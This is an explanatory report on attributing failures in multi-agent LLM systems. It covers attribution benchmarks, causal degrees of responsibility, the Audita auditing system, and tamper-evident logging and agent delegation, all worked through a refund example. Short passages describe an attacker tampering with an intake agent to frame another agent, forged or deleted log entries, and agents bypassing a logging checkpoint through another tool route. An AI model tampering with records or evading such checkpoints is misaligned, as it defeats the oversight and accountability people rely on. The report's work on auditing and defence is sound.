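GPT-4o is an old model, and attribution has improved a lot since the first tests. One approach is to train a model for this. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, they had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, propose a correction to the first step, then re-ran the system to see whether it succeeded. If it still failed, they moved on to the next step. They also planted errors in successful runs, which brought the total to more than 2,000 examples.

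They used these to train a small model, rewarding it for naming the right agent and giving it partial credit for a step close to the right one. When it wasn't given the correct answers, the trained model found the decisive step in 37.3% of the shorter Who&When traces and 20.7% of the longer ones, up from 5.6% and 3.5% before training.

In one example, a system gave the wrong answer when asked to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula. The untrained model attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6. The trained model traced it to step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11. The researchers chose this example, but it shows why the first visible error is often not the cause of the failure.

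Another approach is to change what the model reads and keep the model the same. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is. It then gives the model the top 20% of steps, along with those directly before and after them in the chain of calls. GPT-5 found 16.3% of decisive steps when it read the traces directly and 29.9% when it used DuoTrace. This fits well with the TraceElephant results. Investigators should record everything, but a model does better when it reads only a selection of the record.

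*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backwards from the failure. It maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then follows the error forward to separate the step that introduced it from those that passed it on. This leaves at most four candidate steps. A language model then judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

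FAMAS, from *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), re-runs the failed task many times and uses statistics on the runs to rank suspicious actions. Unlike AgenTracer and EMFA, it needs the correct answer to the task.

The table compares the methods on Who&When. The figures for all 184 traces weight the shorter and longer groups by size.

| Method | Right agent, all 184 traces | Right step, 126 shorter traces | Right step, 58 longer traces |
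|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once, no correct answer | 52% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, no correct answer | 28% | 15% | 9% |
| FAMAS, with the correct answer | 58% | 24% | 41% |
| AgenTracer, no correct answer | 64% | 37% | 21% |
| EMFA, no correct answer | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT, an existing attribution method | 72% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, all at once | Not tested | 45–50% | Not tested |

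DuoTrace combined with CORRECT has the highest overall scores of these, at 72.3% for identifying the agent and 50.0% for identifying the step. Liao and colleagues claim that EMFA has the best step accuracy on both groups of traces, but they did not compare it with CORRECT, which scored 51.6% on the shorter traces even without DuoTrace. On the longer traces, EMFA leads DuoTrace with CORRECT by only one trace, 19 to 18.

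The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest models of 2026, are from Zhao and colleagues. They had the models read each trace all at once, with no special method or training, and cut long steps to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 scored 45.2% in the same kind of test. With only 126 traces, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of the leading models means little.

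All these methods analyze the same 184 traces that GPT-4o analyzed in 2025. Weighted by the number of traces, the best of the original three methods found about 20% of the decisive steps, even when given the correct answer. The best method now finds 50%. The logs did not change, so they must have contained much of the information that the earlier methods missed. The first results therefore did not prove that logs cannot identify the agent at fault.

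The newer scores may be too optimistic, though. Researchers have been refining their methods against the same small public dataset for over a year, and some of the gains may not carry over to other systems. EMFA's step accuracy on the shorter traces fell from 50% to about 40% when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with newer open-weight models, possibly because they had fitted its instructions to GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four published methods, including AgenTracer and FAMAS, and could not match the reported results.

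### Failures of coordination

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues classify the ways in which multi-agent systems fail, whereas the methods above try to find the agent responsible. According to the AgenTracer paper, they found failure rates of up to 86.7% in popular systems and identified fourteen common patterns of failure, including poor division of tasks and agents departing from their assigned roles.

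Such a classification can describe problems that a search for one bad step would misrepresent. In the version of the refund case where the checking agent needs fifteen seconds and the retailer's system waits only ten, changing either setting would have fixed the problem, and neither setting was a mistake that an agent made during the run. Saying that the two systems had incompatible time limits describes the failure better than naming an agent, and it gives engineers something to fix.

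In the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, agents that planned and coordinated the work were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, while agents that dealt with websites, files or code were responsible for around half or more. If one agent coordinates the system, an investigator can at least start with that agent, but there may be no such agent when several companies' agents interact.

Loops also make it hard to identify the responsible agent. Two agents may keep asking each other for the same missing document until the system stops, even though each request is reasonable on its own. Liao and colleagues search for such loops separately and attribute each one to the earliest step that started it or kept it going. When they removed this part of EMFA, its step accuracy on the shorter traces fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Loops therefore seem to matter, but choosing the earliest step is partly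 a convention. An engineer can start there, but the choice doesn't show that the other agent did nothing wrong.

### From debugging to proof

Chen and colleagues describe failure attribution as a task for developers who want to repair a system. Unreliable attribution can still help with this. AgenTracer misidentified most of the decisive steps in Who&When, yet its feedback improved the performance of several multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. A developer who follows a bad suggestion loses some time and can try something else, but a vendor that loses a lawsuit because of a wrong attribution cannot simply try again.

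Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely to be true than not. An accuracy of 72% is an average over a benchmark, so it doesn't show that a program's answer in a particular case meets that standard. A program could be right about nearly every obvious failure but wrong about most of the subtle ones, which companies are much more likely to go to court over. None of these benchmarks tests whether a company had a duty to catch the error or took reasonable care.

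The test conditions also made it easier to find the agent at fault. The researchers ran the systems themselves and had no reason to hide anything. Nobody had forged or deleted entries, and no company was withholding its part of the log.

In another respect, the scores understate how useful logs are, because they measure how well programs read them. A retailer with 8,100 euros at stake can pay a person to read the log. The Who&When experts needed about half an hour per trace, which would cost far less than the amount in dispute. Automated attribution matters more when there are thousands of small failures, or when too little is at stake to justify hiring an expert.

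An expert reading the refund log would still have to decide which rule to apply. If the contract makes the vendor responsible for any large refund that goes unchecked, the missed check matters more than the misread amount, even though the misreading came first.

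## How responsibility is divided when several agents contributed

Most failure-attribution methods identify only one agent as responsible, even when several made mistakes. In the refund case, they would select either the intake agent or the checking agent, depending on which rule they use.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still looks for a single decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible attributions. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a language model name several responsible agents but does not grade how responsible each one was. Computer scientists have had a way to grade responsibility since 2004, and it builds on much older arguments in law and philosophy.

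### Causes that fail the but-for test

Under the but-for test, a mistake caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. In the refund case, the misreading and the missed check both count as causes. But the test gives strange results in other cases.

Suppose the retailer has no checking agent but runs two intake agents on every message, and its system pays the larger of the amounts they report. Both agents misread 900 as 9,000. If only one of them had made the error, the system would still have paid 9,000, so under the but-for test neither agent caused the loss.

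Or suppose that each intake agent sends its own payment order. The bank pays 9,000 on the first order and rejects the second as a duplicate. If the first agent had sent nothing, the bank would have paid the second order instead. The first agent's order therefore fails the but-for test, even though it is the one the bank paid.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* that handles both cases. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains that it starts from a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on the others. For the original refund, let I be 1 if the intake agent misreads the amount, C be 1 if the checking agent stays silent, and L be 1 if the retailer loses money. Then

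L = min(I, C),

so the retailer loses money only if both things go wrong. With two intake agents and no check, the equation is L = max(I₁, I₂), and one misreading is enough.

Roughly, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of changing or fixing other factors so that the outcome depends on X. With those factors set that way, the outcome must still occur as long as X does, even if we restore any of the remaining variables to the values they actually had.
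3. X includes nothing superfluous.

When both intake agents misread the amount, the first agent's misreading is a cause of the loss, because the loss would have depended on it if the second agent had read 900. The same reasoning applies to the second agent.

With the duplicate orders, the first order passes because the loss would depend on it if the second agent had sent nothing. The second order does not pass. The loss would depend on it if the first agent had sent nothing, but the bank actually rejected the second order. If we restore that rejection in the scenario where the first agent sent nothing, the loss disappears even though the second agent sent its order, which violates condition 2.

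This reasoning requires the model to include a variable that records which order the bank paid. Without that variable, both orders count as causes. An investigator therefore needs a log that links the payment to a particular order, as the "called from" field does in the refund log.

### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Actual causation is all or nothing. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a *degree of responsibility*:

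degree = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the contributor in question. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

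In the refund case, no other change is needed before the misreading or the missed check becomes decisive (k = 0), so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If two intake agents misread the amount and nothing checks them, one other change is needed before either agent becomes decisive (k = 1), so each has a degree of 1/2.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a total among contributors. To divide a loss among agents, the method starts with every agent behaving correctly, adds their mistakes one at a time, and assigns the loss to the agent whose mistake makes it appear. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Friedenberg and Halpern used this method in 2019 to divide a group's blame among its members.

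When one agent misreads and the other misses the check, the loss appears once we add the second mistake, whichever that is. If both agents misread and there is no check, the first mistake is enough to cause the loss. In both cases, each agent's mistake triggers the loss in half of the possible orders, so each agent's Shapley value is 1/2.

| Case | Whose correction alone would have prevented the loss | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
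|---|---|---|---|
| One misreading and a missed check | Either agent's | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Two misreadings, no checking agent | Neither agent's | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Two misreadings and a missed check | The checking agent's | 1/2, 1/2 and 1 | 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 |
| Two payment orders, the second rejected | Neither agent's | 1/2 or 1 for the first, 0 for the second | 1/2 and 1/2 |

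The first order in the last row has a degree of responsibility of 1 if we may imagine that the first agent sent nothing and the bank still rejected the second order. Chockler and Halpern, whose own example involves two people throwing rocks at a bottle, suggest that we might exclude such an unreasonable scenario. We would then have to imagine that the second agent sent nothing, which makes the degree 1/2. The Shapley value is calculated from which combinations of orders would produce a loss, so it assigns half the responsibility to the second order, even though the bank never paid it.

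A degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on one contributor alone, and the degrees need not add up to 1. If the retailer and the vendor each had to pay the loss multiplied by their degree, they would pay a total of 16,200 euros for a loss of 8,100. The Shapley value divides the 8,100 euros exactly, assigning 4,050 to each, but it does not distinguish a loss that either agent could have prevented from one that neither could have prevented alone.

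An engineer needs to know that difference to decide what to repair. In the original refund case, repairing either agent would prevent the same loss next time, but if either agent alone could cause the loss, both need repair. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted faults in simulated payment systems and tried repairing them one at a time. This method identified a cause in all 126 episodes where two faults did harm only together, but in none of the 70 where either fault was enough. Searching for the smallest set of faults to repair together worked in every episode.

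Shapley values also depend more than degrees of responsibility on which agents are counted. The bank's payment agent could have refused the order, so it was a but-for cause too. Adding it to the calculation would reduce the other two agents' shares from 4,050 to 2,700 euros each, but their degrees of responsibility would stay at 1. The smaller share gives the vendor a reason to bring the bank into the dispute, even if the bank was blameless.

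Neither measure determines what a court should award. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often doesn't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because another also caused the harm. A low degree of responsibility may show that many others contributed, but it isn't an excuse. This matters for large groups of agents. Each voter in a 1,001 to 0 vote has a degree of only 1/501, and a company whose pricing agent was one of a thousand that pushed up prices could cite a similarly small figure.

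The degree of responsibility also ignores the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Both people get the same degree, although many of us would hold the first more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each person by the size of their load. Their formula gives 0.9 and 0.1 if either load alone would have broken the porch, but it still gives each person 1 when both loads are needed, as in their example.

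### Causes that the model leaves out

A causal model can only identify causes it has variables for. As Halpern notes, a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. He considers it an advantage that his definition makes people argue about which model better describes the world. But even with a precise definition of causation, the retailer and the vendor may just end up disputing which model to use.

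Sharma's simulations show how much that choice can matter. In one kind of episode, an agent asks a payment processor about a customer's payment and learns that it is still pending. The agent waits, asks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through, but the confirmation message got lost, so the customer has paid but never receives the goods.

A method that considers only agents' actions can blame only an agent. It did so in all 365 episodes where the real cause was a message-delivery fault, and repairing the actions it identified would have recovered none of the money. Sharma acknowledges that this error follows from the method's design, so the simulations measure only how much it costs. They also used simple, predictable programs instead of language models. Still, the same problem could easily arise in the refund case. If the checking agent objected but its message got lost, an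 investigator who considers only the agents' actions will blame the wrong party.

Omissions raise a harder problem, because countless things did not happen. The checking agent did not object to the refund, but neither did the bank's payment agent, the retailer's finance director or the customer. An objection from any of them might have prevented the loss. We single out the checking agent because it was supposed to object. An investigator therefore needs to know each party's duties before deciding which omissions to include in the causal model.

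### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which takes into account what a party knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the party considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

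Suppose the vendor runs its checking agent without a backup because it believes there is a 90% chance that a human also reviews every large refund and would catch any mistake. The vendor's degree of responsibility for a mistaken refund is 0 if a human does review large refunds, since an outage then makes no difference, and 1 if nobody does. The vendor's degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But if the contract said that no human would review these refunds, the retailer could argue that the calculation should use what the vendor ought to have believed, which would make the vendor's degree of blame 1.

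Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives available to each party, both of which matter for moral responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that responsibility may depend on what an agent was capable of doing.

### Combining causes with duties

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a system that combines degrees of responsibility with a list of each agent's duties. It works on a record of signed messages, in which each message identifies the earlier messages it responds to, and it proceeds in five steps:

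1. Somebody specifies the outcome to investigate, such as a refund larger than the customer requested.
2. Audita traces the messages that led to the outcome and drops any command whose effect never reached it.
3. It calculates degrees of responsibility for the remaining messages, and for any required messages that nobody sent.
4. It re-runs the system without each suspected cause, and reports only those whose removal makes the outcome sufficiently less likely.
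5. It checks whether each agent breached any of its duties.

Audita bases its verdict on the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. Du and Chen intend the verdict to inform courts, regulators and insurers, who would still decide on liability.

The table applies this approach to the refund. In this version, the customer wrote 900, the checking agent failed to run, and an added identity agent should have confirmed who the customer was.

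| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record the amount the customer wrote | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Checking | Object to refunds above 5,000 without approval | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Payment | Carry out valid orders unchanged | No | 1 | Involved but not culpable |
| Identity | Confirm the customer's identity | Yes, it skipped the check | 0, because the customer was genuine | In breach, but not a cause |

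A method that names one culprit could report at most one of these four findings. The approach is especially useful for the bank, whose payment agent has the same degree of responsibility as the two agents that made mistakes. Du and Chen label such agents "conduits", meaning they faithfully passed on what they received.

### Testing the approach

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language-model agents that solved school arithmetic problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults in three sets of 480 problems, then measured each method's error, meaning how far its verdicts were from the correct degrees of responsibility.

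| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error was less than a third of the judge's. The difference between its two full versions is too small to mean much, but Audita did not need the correct answers, which is encouraging because a real investigator may not have them.

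Without duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its whole advantage over that method comes from the duties. But the correct degrees in this test also count only agents that breached a duty, which should favor a method that uses duties. The result shows that Audita can apply its own concept of culpability accurately, but not that a court would agree with the concept.

Du and Chen also found that almost every failure in these tests had joint causes. They report a share of 95–98%, but their counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. Typically, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator, which had a duty to combine the answers properly, let it through. They had expected very few joint failures because they planted only one fault in each case.

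The exact share is specific to this system, but the reason for it applies more widely. If a system includes an agent whose job is to stop other agents' errors, most harmful errors will involve both the agent that made the error and the one that failed to stop it. The refund system has this design, as do many companies' financial controls. In 58.7% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, a verifying or coordinating agent stayed silent during the decisive error, and the official label did not name it. That doesn't prove these agents were at fault, since some may have had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

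For a second test, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents that draws on 42 public records of real accidents. Audita made no errors on the main types of incident, including those involving causes that were each sufficient on their own, pre-empted commands and omissions. The judge's average error was about 0.3. One pair of incidents had identical messages, but the second robot command took effect in only one of them. Any method that used only the messages had to give both incidents the same verdict, so it got one wrong.

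The most worrying result for language-model judges came from 300 accidents that no agent had caused. The judge named a culprit in every run, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none", while Audita never named one. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and newer models may do better. But a company should not treat a judge's answer as evidence of fault until it has tested the judge on failures that were nobody's fault.

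Whenever several things had gone wrong in the real accidents in the collection, all of them had been necessary for the accident to happen. Separately sufficient causes may therefore be rarer in practice than in philosophy, at least for industrial robots. They could be more common among AI agents, because two intake agents that use the same model might well misread the same message in the same way.

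### The same facts under a different standard

Du and Chen also kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

In one version of the refund case, the checking agent needs fifteen seconds but the retailer's system waits only ten. The retailer and the vendor could accept every entry in the log and still disagree about who was at fault, because fault depends on what each had a duty to do. If the vendor had a duty to reply within ten seconds, it breached that duty. If it only had to reply within the fifteen seconds stated in its documentation, it did nothing wrong, and the retailer may have breached its own duty to read that documentation.

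The 69.8% depends on the incidents and standards Du and Chen chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes would depend on duties. It does show that a verdict of culpability means little unless the standard used to reach it is also stated.

### Framed agents and honest errors

An agent that follows all its rules can still be a cause of harm because of what others do. Suppose an address agent correctly confirms a customer's address, but somebody has tampered with the intake agent so that it changes 900 to 9,000 whenever it sees such a confirmation and otherwise behaves normally. Without the confirmation, the retailer would have lost nothing, so the address agent is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, as a perfect log would confirm.

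An attacker can also change another agent's degree of responsibility by withholding an action. Suppose two faulty orders are on their way to the bank and either would cause the loss. If an attacker withdraws one, the loss now depends on the other, and the agent that sent the remaining order sees its degree of responsibility rise from 1/2 to 1, although it has done nothing differently.

Du and Chen ran two attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The attacks raised an innocent agent's degree of responsibility to 1 every time, but Audita never classified that agent as culpable. Du and Chen also prove that if culpability requires a breach in an agent's own conduct, nobody else's conduct can make a rule-following agent culpable. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it is a strong reason not to assign blame from causal degrees alone. Audita could also identify the attacker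 in each incident by comparing each agent's behaviour with a reference policy declared for that agent.

A second theorem shows that where honest errors are possible, no standard based only on the record lets an auditor clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every harmful error. Suppose the customer's handwriting is so unclear that the intake agent reads 900 as 9,000 despite following every instruction. Under any standard based only on the record, Audita must either accept this conduct and miss an error that caused harm, or condemn it and find fault with an agent that followed the rules.

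An auditor who knew the correct amount could catch the error, but would then be doing the intake agent's job as well as judging how it was done. For the arithmetic problems, the auditor would have to solve them again. The theorem also applies to human auditors who have only the record.

Excusing honest errors seems right if the aim is to decide who deserves blame, but it leaves the retailer with a loss of 8,100 euros and nobody at fault. Strict liability could still determine who pays.

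### How far to trust Audita

Audita is new, and the evidence for it comes from one preprint. Du and Chen designed the system, most of the tests and the definition of a correct answer. They wrote separate code to calculate the correct answers for CulpaBench, which makes a programming error less likely to explain the perfect scores. But both programs use the same definitions, so their agreement is little evidence that the definitions are right. There seem to be no independent tests yet. Sharma's work supports the general point about separately sufficient causes, but it does not test Audita.

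Audita also does not always outperform simpler methods. With the smallest model Du and Chen tried, its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for Shapley values. All the incidents were simulated. Audita requires a definite event at a definite time, so it could not handle a gradual rise in prices caused by many companies' agents.

Re-running a system exactly is also difficult. Du and Chen used open models with fixed settings and ran one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. With a closed model hosted by a provider, an investigator could only repeat the run many times and estimate how often the outcome changed. In the refund case, the retailer would also need the vendor and the bank to make their agents available. Du and Chen applied a reduced version of Audita to the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with between 41.3% and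 51.1% for the language-model judge.

Exact degrees of responsibility also take much longer to calculate for large incidents. The time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, from about 1 second for 8 causes to 15 seconds for 12 and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 causes would take about 47 days. Chockler and Halpern proved that the calculation is hard in general, so faster computers would help only a little. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) suggests approximating the degree by sampling. An estimate might be enough for an engineer deciding what to repair, but a company facing a large claim would probably dispute it.

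### Where the duties come from

A log can show that the intake agent recorded 9,000, that the checking agent never ran, and that the bank paid on a particular order. If the companies can re-run their agents, they can find out whether an objection would have stopped the payment. With these facts and an agreed causal model, they can calculate the degrees of responsibility.

They have to look elsewhere to find out who was supposed to object, how quickly, and what the vendor should have known about the retailer's other controls. The contract may cover some of this, and courts may have to fill the gaps by asking what a reasonable company would have done. The companies could avoid much of the dispute by writing the duties down in a form that a program can check before they connect their agents, and by recording when those duties change.

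However, whoever writes the duties has a lot of power over the verdict. Suppose the retailer is much larger than the vendor and insists that the checking agent respond to every large refund within one second, even during an outage. The vendor will then be in breach whenever its service goes down, however careful it has been. Audita's guarantee protects agents that follow the rules, so it does little for an agent that cannot comply.

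## Whether the log is authentic, complete and tied to a responsible party

Degrees of responsibility are only worth calculating if the log entries used to calculate them are genuine. In the refund case, the retailer keeps four of the five entries and would benefit if the log made the vendor look responsible. An investigator needs to know whether anyone has changed the log, whether it leaves out anything important, and who is responsible for each agent. If the log includes the agents' reasoning, the investigator also has to decide how much of it to believe.

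### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose entry 3 originally recorded that the call to the checking agent failed because the retailer's network was down. After the loss, one of the retailer's engineers changes "Failed" to "Delivered" to make the missed check look like the vendor's fault. If the log is an ordinary database table, the change leaves no trace.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. This helps only if an engineer cannot turn the restriction off, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs the storage.

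A hash chain lets an auditor detect changes by calculation. The retailer's system applies a hash function, H, to each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

h₂ = H(entry 2)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

h₄ = H(entry 4, h₃)

Changing one word in entry 3 changes h₃, which changes h₄. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hashes stop matching at entry 3. However, the engineer can also recalculate h₃ and h₄ and store the new values, which leaves a consistent chain. To catch this, somebody outside the retailer must already hold the original h₄. For example, the retailer could send its latest hash to the bank every minute.

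A Merkle tree makes it easier to check a single entry. The system hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

a = H(entry 2), b = H(entry 3), c = H(entry 4)

d = H(a, b)

root = H(d, c)

Suppose the vendor received the root on the day of the refund and now wants to check entry 3. The retailer sends it entry 3 and the hashes a and c. The vendor calculates b, d and the root, then compares this root with the one it already has. It doesn't need to see entries 2 and 4. In a log of a million entries, the vendor would need only about 20 hashes to check one.

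A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry. The intake agent signs its payment order with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The retailer then cannot plausibly claim that the bank invented the figure of 9,000.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections in four levels.

| Level | Protection | If someone changes "Failed" to "Delivered" |
|---|---|---|
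| 0: None | Anyone with access can edit entries | Nobody can detect it |
| 1: Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | An auditor has to trust whoever runs the storage |
| 2: Hash-chained | Each hash depends on the entries before it | The hashes stop matching, unless the engineer rebuilds the chain |
| 3: Signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures | An outsider can detect it without relying on the retailer's system, unless the engineer also has the signing key |

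The scale leaves out who holds the signing key, which matters a great deal in a dispute. If the retailer's agent signs entry 3, the retailer can sign a second version later. A receipt signed by the vendor would be much better evidence that the call arrived.

None of these protections shows that an entry is true. The intake agent can validly sign an entry of 9,000 when the customer wrote 900. If the retailer's software wrongly records "Delivered" from the start, the hash chain will preserve the error. A signature also doesn't prove authorship if somebody has stolen the key, so Du and Chen have to assume that nobody steals keys from the agents in their Audita system.

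Du and Chen tested how well signing protects a record by making the same forgeries in a signed record and in an unsigned copy. Every forgery in the signed record failed verification, and Audita's verdict stayed the same. The forgeries in the unsigned copy made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 tests.

Deletions are harder to handle because a signature can't stop someone from destroying a file. But in Audita, later messages still cite the deleted one. Audita flags the gap, identifies the missing message's author and reports a range for each degree of responsibility instead of a single figure. In Du and Chen's tests, the range always contained the true value.

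These results follow largely from the design, as Du and Chen acknowledge for their formal version of the claim, but the results still show how easily someone can manipulate an unprotected log. Protection against this is rare, and Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

### Influence outside the recorded channel

Hashes and signatures can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose the checking agent consults a shared spreadsheet of trusted customers, and a sales assistant has added this customer by hand. The agent sees the name and lets the refund through. Every entry in the log is genuine, but none mentions the spreadsheet.

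Audita's guarantees depend on agents influencing one another only through the recorded channel. Du and Chen accept that no auditor working from the record can detect influence by other routes, such as a shared environment or an instruction given elsewhere.

Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel to measure the effect. By their measure, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible. But in 1,200 simulated cases, Audita never assigned anyone more responsibility than they had. An auditor with such an incomplete record would overlook some contributors but not exaggerate anyone else's part.

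That is fairly reassuring about the agents in the log, but less so for the person who lost money. In the spreadsheet example, the auditor would correctly find that the checking agent let the refund through, but would never learn about the sales assistant. The 0.157 figure also comes from a simulation whose designers knew what they had hidden. A real auditor would not know whether 31%, 3% or none of the coordination was missing.

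Companies can narrow the gap by recording actions at a point that agents cannot avoid. Surapani and colleagues compare several places for a checkpoint and find that one next to the model captures most of the task, but an agent can bypass it by calling a tool through another route. A checkpoint at the bank is much harder to bypass, but often captures only whose credential came with the order. Keeping both records and comparing them therefore makes sense. If the bank's log contains a payment with no matching order in the retailer's log, the retailer knows that something is missing.

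### From an action to a principal

Entry 4 names the intake agent, but the retailer might run fifty copies of it, each with slightly different instructions. An investigator has to identify the copy, or instance, and then find out on whose authority it acted. Surapani and colleagues say a useful identity record covers the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools it may use, and the scope and duration of its authority.

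Many companies have nothing like this. Agents often log in with a static API key, which is a password for software. If all fifty copies use the same key, the bank cannot tell them apart from each other or from a thief who has copied the key. Surapani and colleagues also warn about "shadow agents", which employees set up without registering them, often using the employees' own permissions or a shared key.

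*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action in question. The person issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and limits what it may do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people already use to let an app read their calendar or to sign in to one website with an account from another.

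In the refund case, the retailer's finance manager could give the intake agent a credential for payments of up to 5,000 euros. The bank would see the manager's authorisation and the limit, and would reject the order for 9,000. The credential would also help an investigator afterwards by connecting the agent's actions to a named person.

This can still go wrong when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the finance manager's credential reaches the intake agent, but the intake agent calls the payment agent with the retailer's general credential. The manager validly authenticated the intake agent, and the bank validly authenticated the retailer, but the manager's name and the 5,000 limit were not passed on. The bank can use its log to show that the order came from the retailer's software, but it can't show that anyone at the retailer had authorised it.

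Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one with no authentication, because it looks legitimate. They describe several proposals in which each agent adds a signed record of the hand-over to the record it received. Some let an agent pass on less authority than it has but never more. The bank could then trace the order back to the finance manager. These proposals are new and work only if every agent in the chain takes part, including those belonging to other companies.

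According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates", which tie a user's authorisation to the contents of a specific transaction. If the customer had signed a mandate for 900 euros, an order for 9,000 would not match it. But if the intake agent had drafted the mandate from its own misreading and a busy manager had signed it, the 9,000-euro order would match.

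That is an example of what Surapani and colleagues call the intent gap. Cryptography can show that a key's holder delegated some authority, but not that a person understood and intended the specific result. They think more cryptography won't help, and suggest asking a human to approve important actions or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction. Human approval is more practical for refunds, if the manager sees the customer's message as well as the amount.

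### Where the 28% figure comes from

Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They add that, if the sample is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance is a non-profit, but Strata Identity commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Strata sells software for managing the identities of people and AI agents, so it has an obvious interest in showing that companies need such software. The Alliance reports in its announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) that it surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, and that its own analysts interpreted the data.

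In the original wording, the 28% said they could reliably trace actions to "a human or system", which is easier than tracing them to a human sponsor. The share that could always find a responsible person may therefore be even lower.

Most of the remaining 72% reported partial traceability. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 46% of respondents said they could trace actions in some environments, 9% said they could not do so at all and 16% were unsure. So about three-quarters reported at least some ability to trace their agents. These are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and nobody tested whether they could trace a particular action. The survey is reasonable evidence that patchy records are common, but it does not measure how often accountability fails.

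### Where standards stand

Companies have used hash chains, signatures and OAuth for years, and OAuth has extensions for detailed permissions and for one service acting on behalf of another. But no settled standard combines these into a record of a task as it passes through several companies' agents.

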